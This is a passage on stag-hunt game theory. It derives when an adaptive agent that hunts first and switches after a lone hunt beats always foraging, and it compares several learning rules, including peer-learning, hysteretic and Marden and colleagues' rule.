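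An agent that can change its behaviour doesn't have to choose between the two in advance. Suppose it plays T rounds of the 2/1/g matrix at g = −6 with a partner who either always hunts or always forages. It can hunt in the first round and switch to foraging if the partner forages. This costs 7 points with a forager and gains 1 point per round with a hunter, so it is better than always foraging if the share of hunters among possible partners is above

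7 / (7 + T).

The threshold is 87.5% for a single round, 41% for ten rounds and 12% for fifty. Hunting the stag first is therefore a reasonable policy even when most partners are unreliable, as long as the agent plays enough rounds with each partner and stops hunting the stag with those who don't join in.

Some rules that reach the stag do not produce such an agent. The peer-learning term is based on the assumption that a partner will learn from the agent's example, so it keeps encouraging the agent to hunt beside a partner whose policy is fixed. A hysteretic learner may keep discounting its losses. Marden and colleagues' rule adapts better. In the scaled version of Aumann's game with ε = 0.001, a content hunter that meets a permanent forager almost always becomes discontent at once, and takes about 16 rounds on average to become content again, nearly always as a forager. It hunts alone in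 about half of those rounds, so it still loses much more than an agent that switches after one lone hunt.
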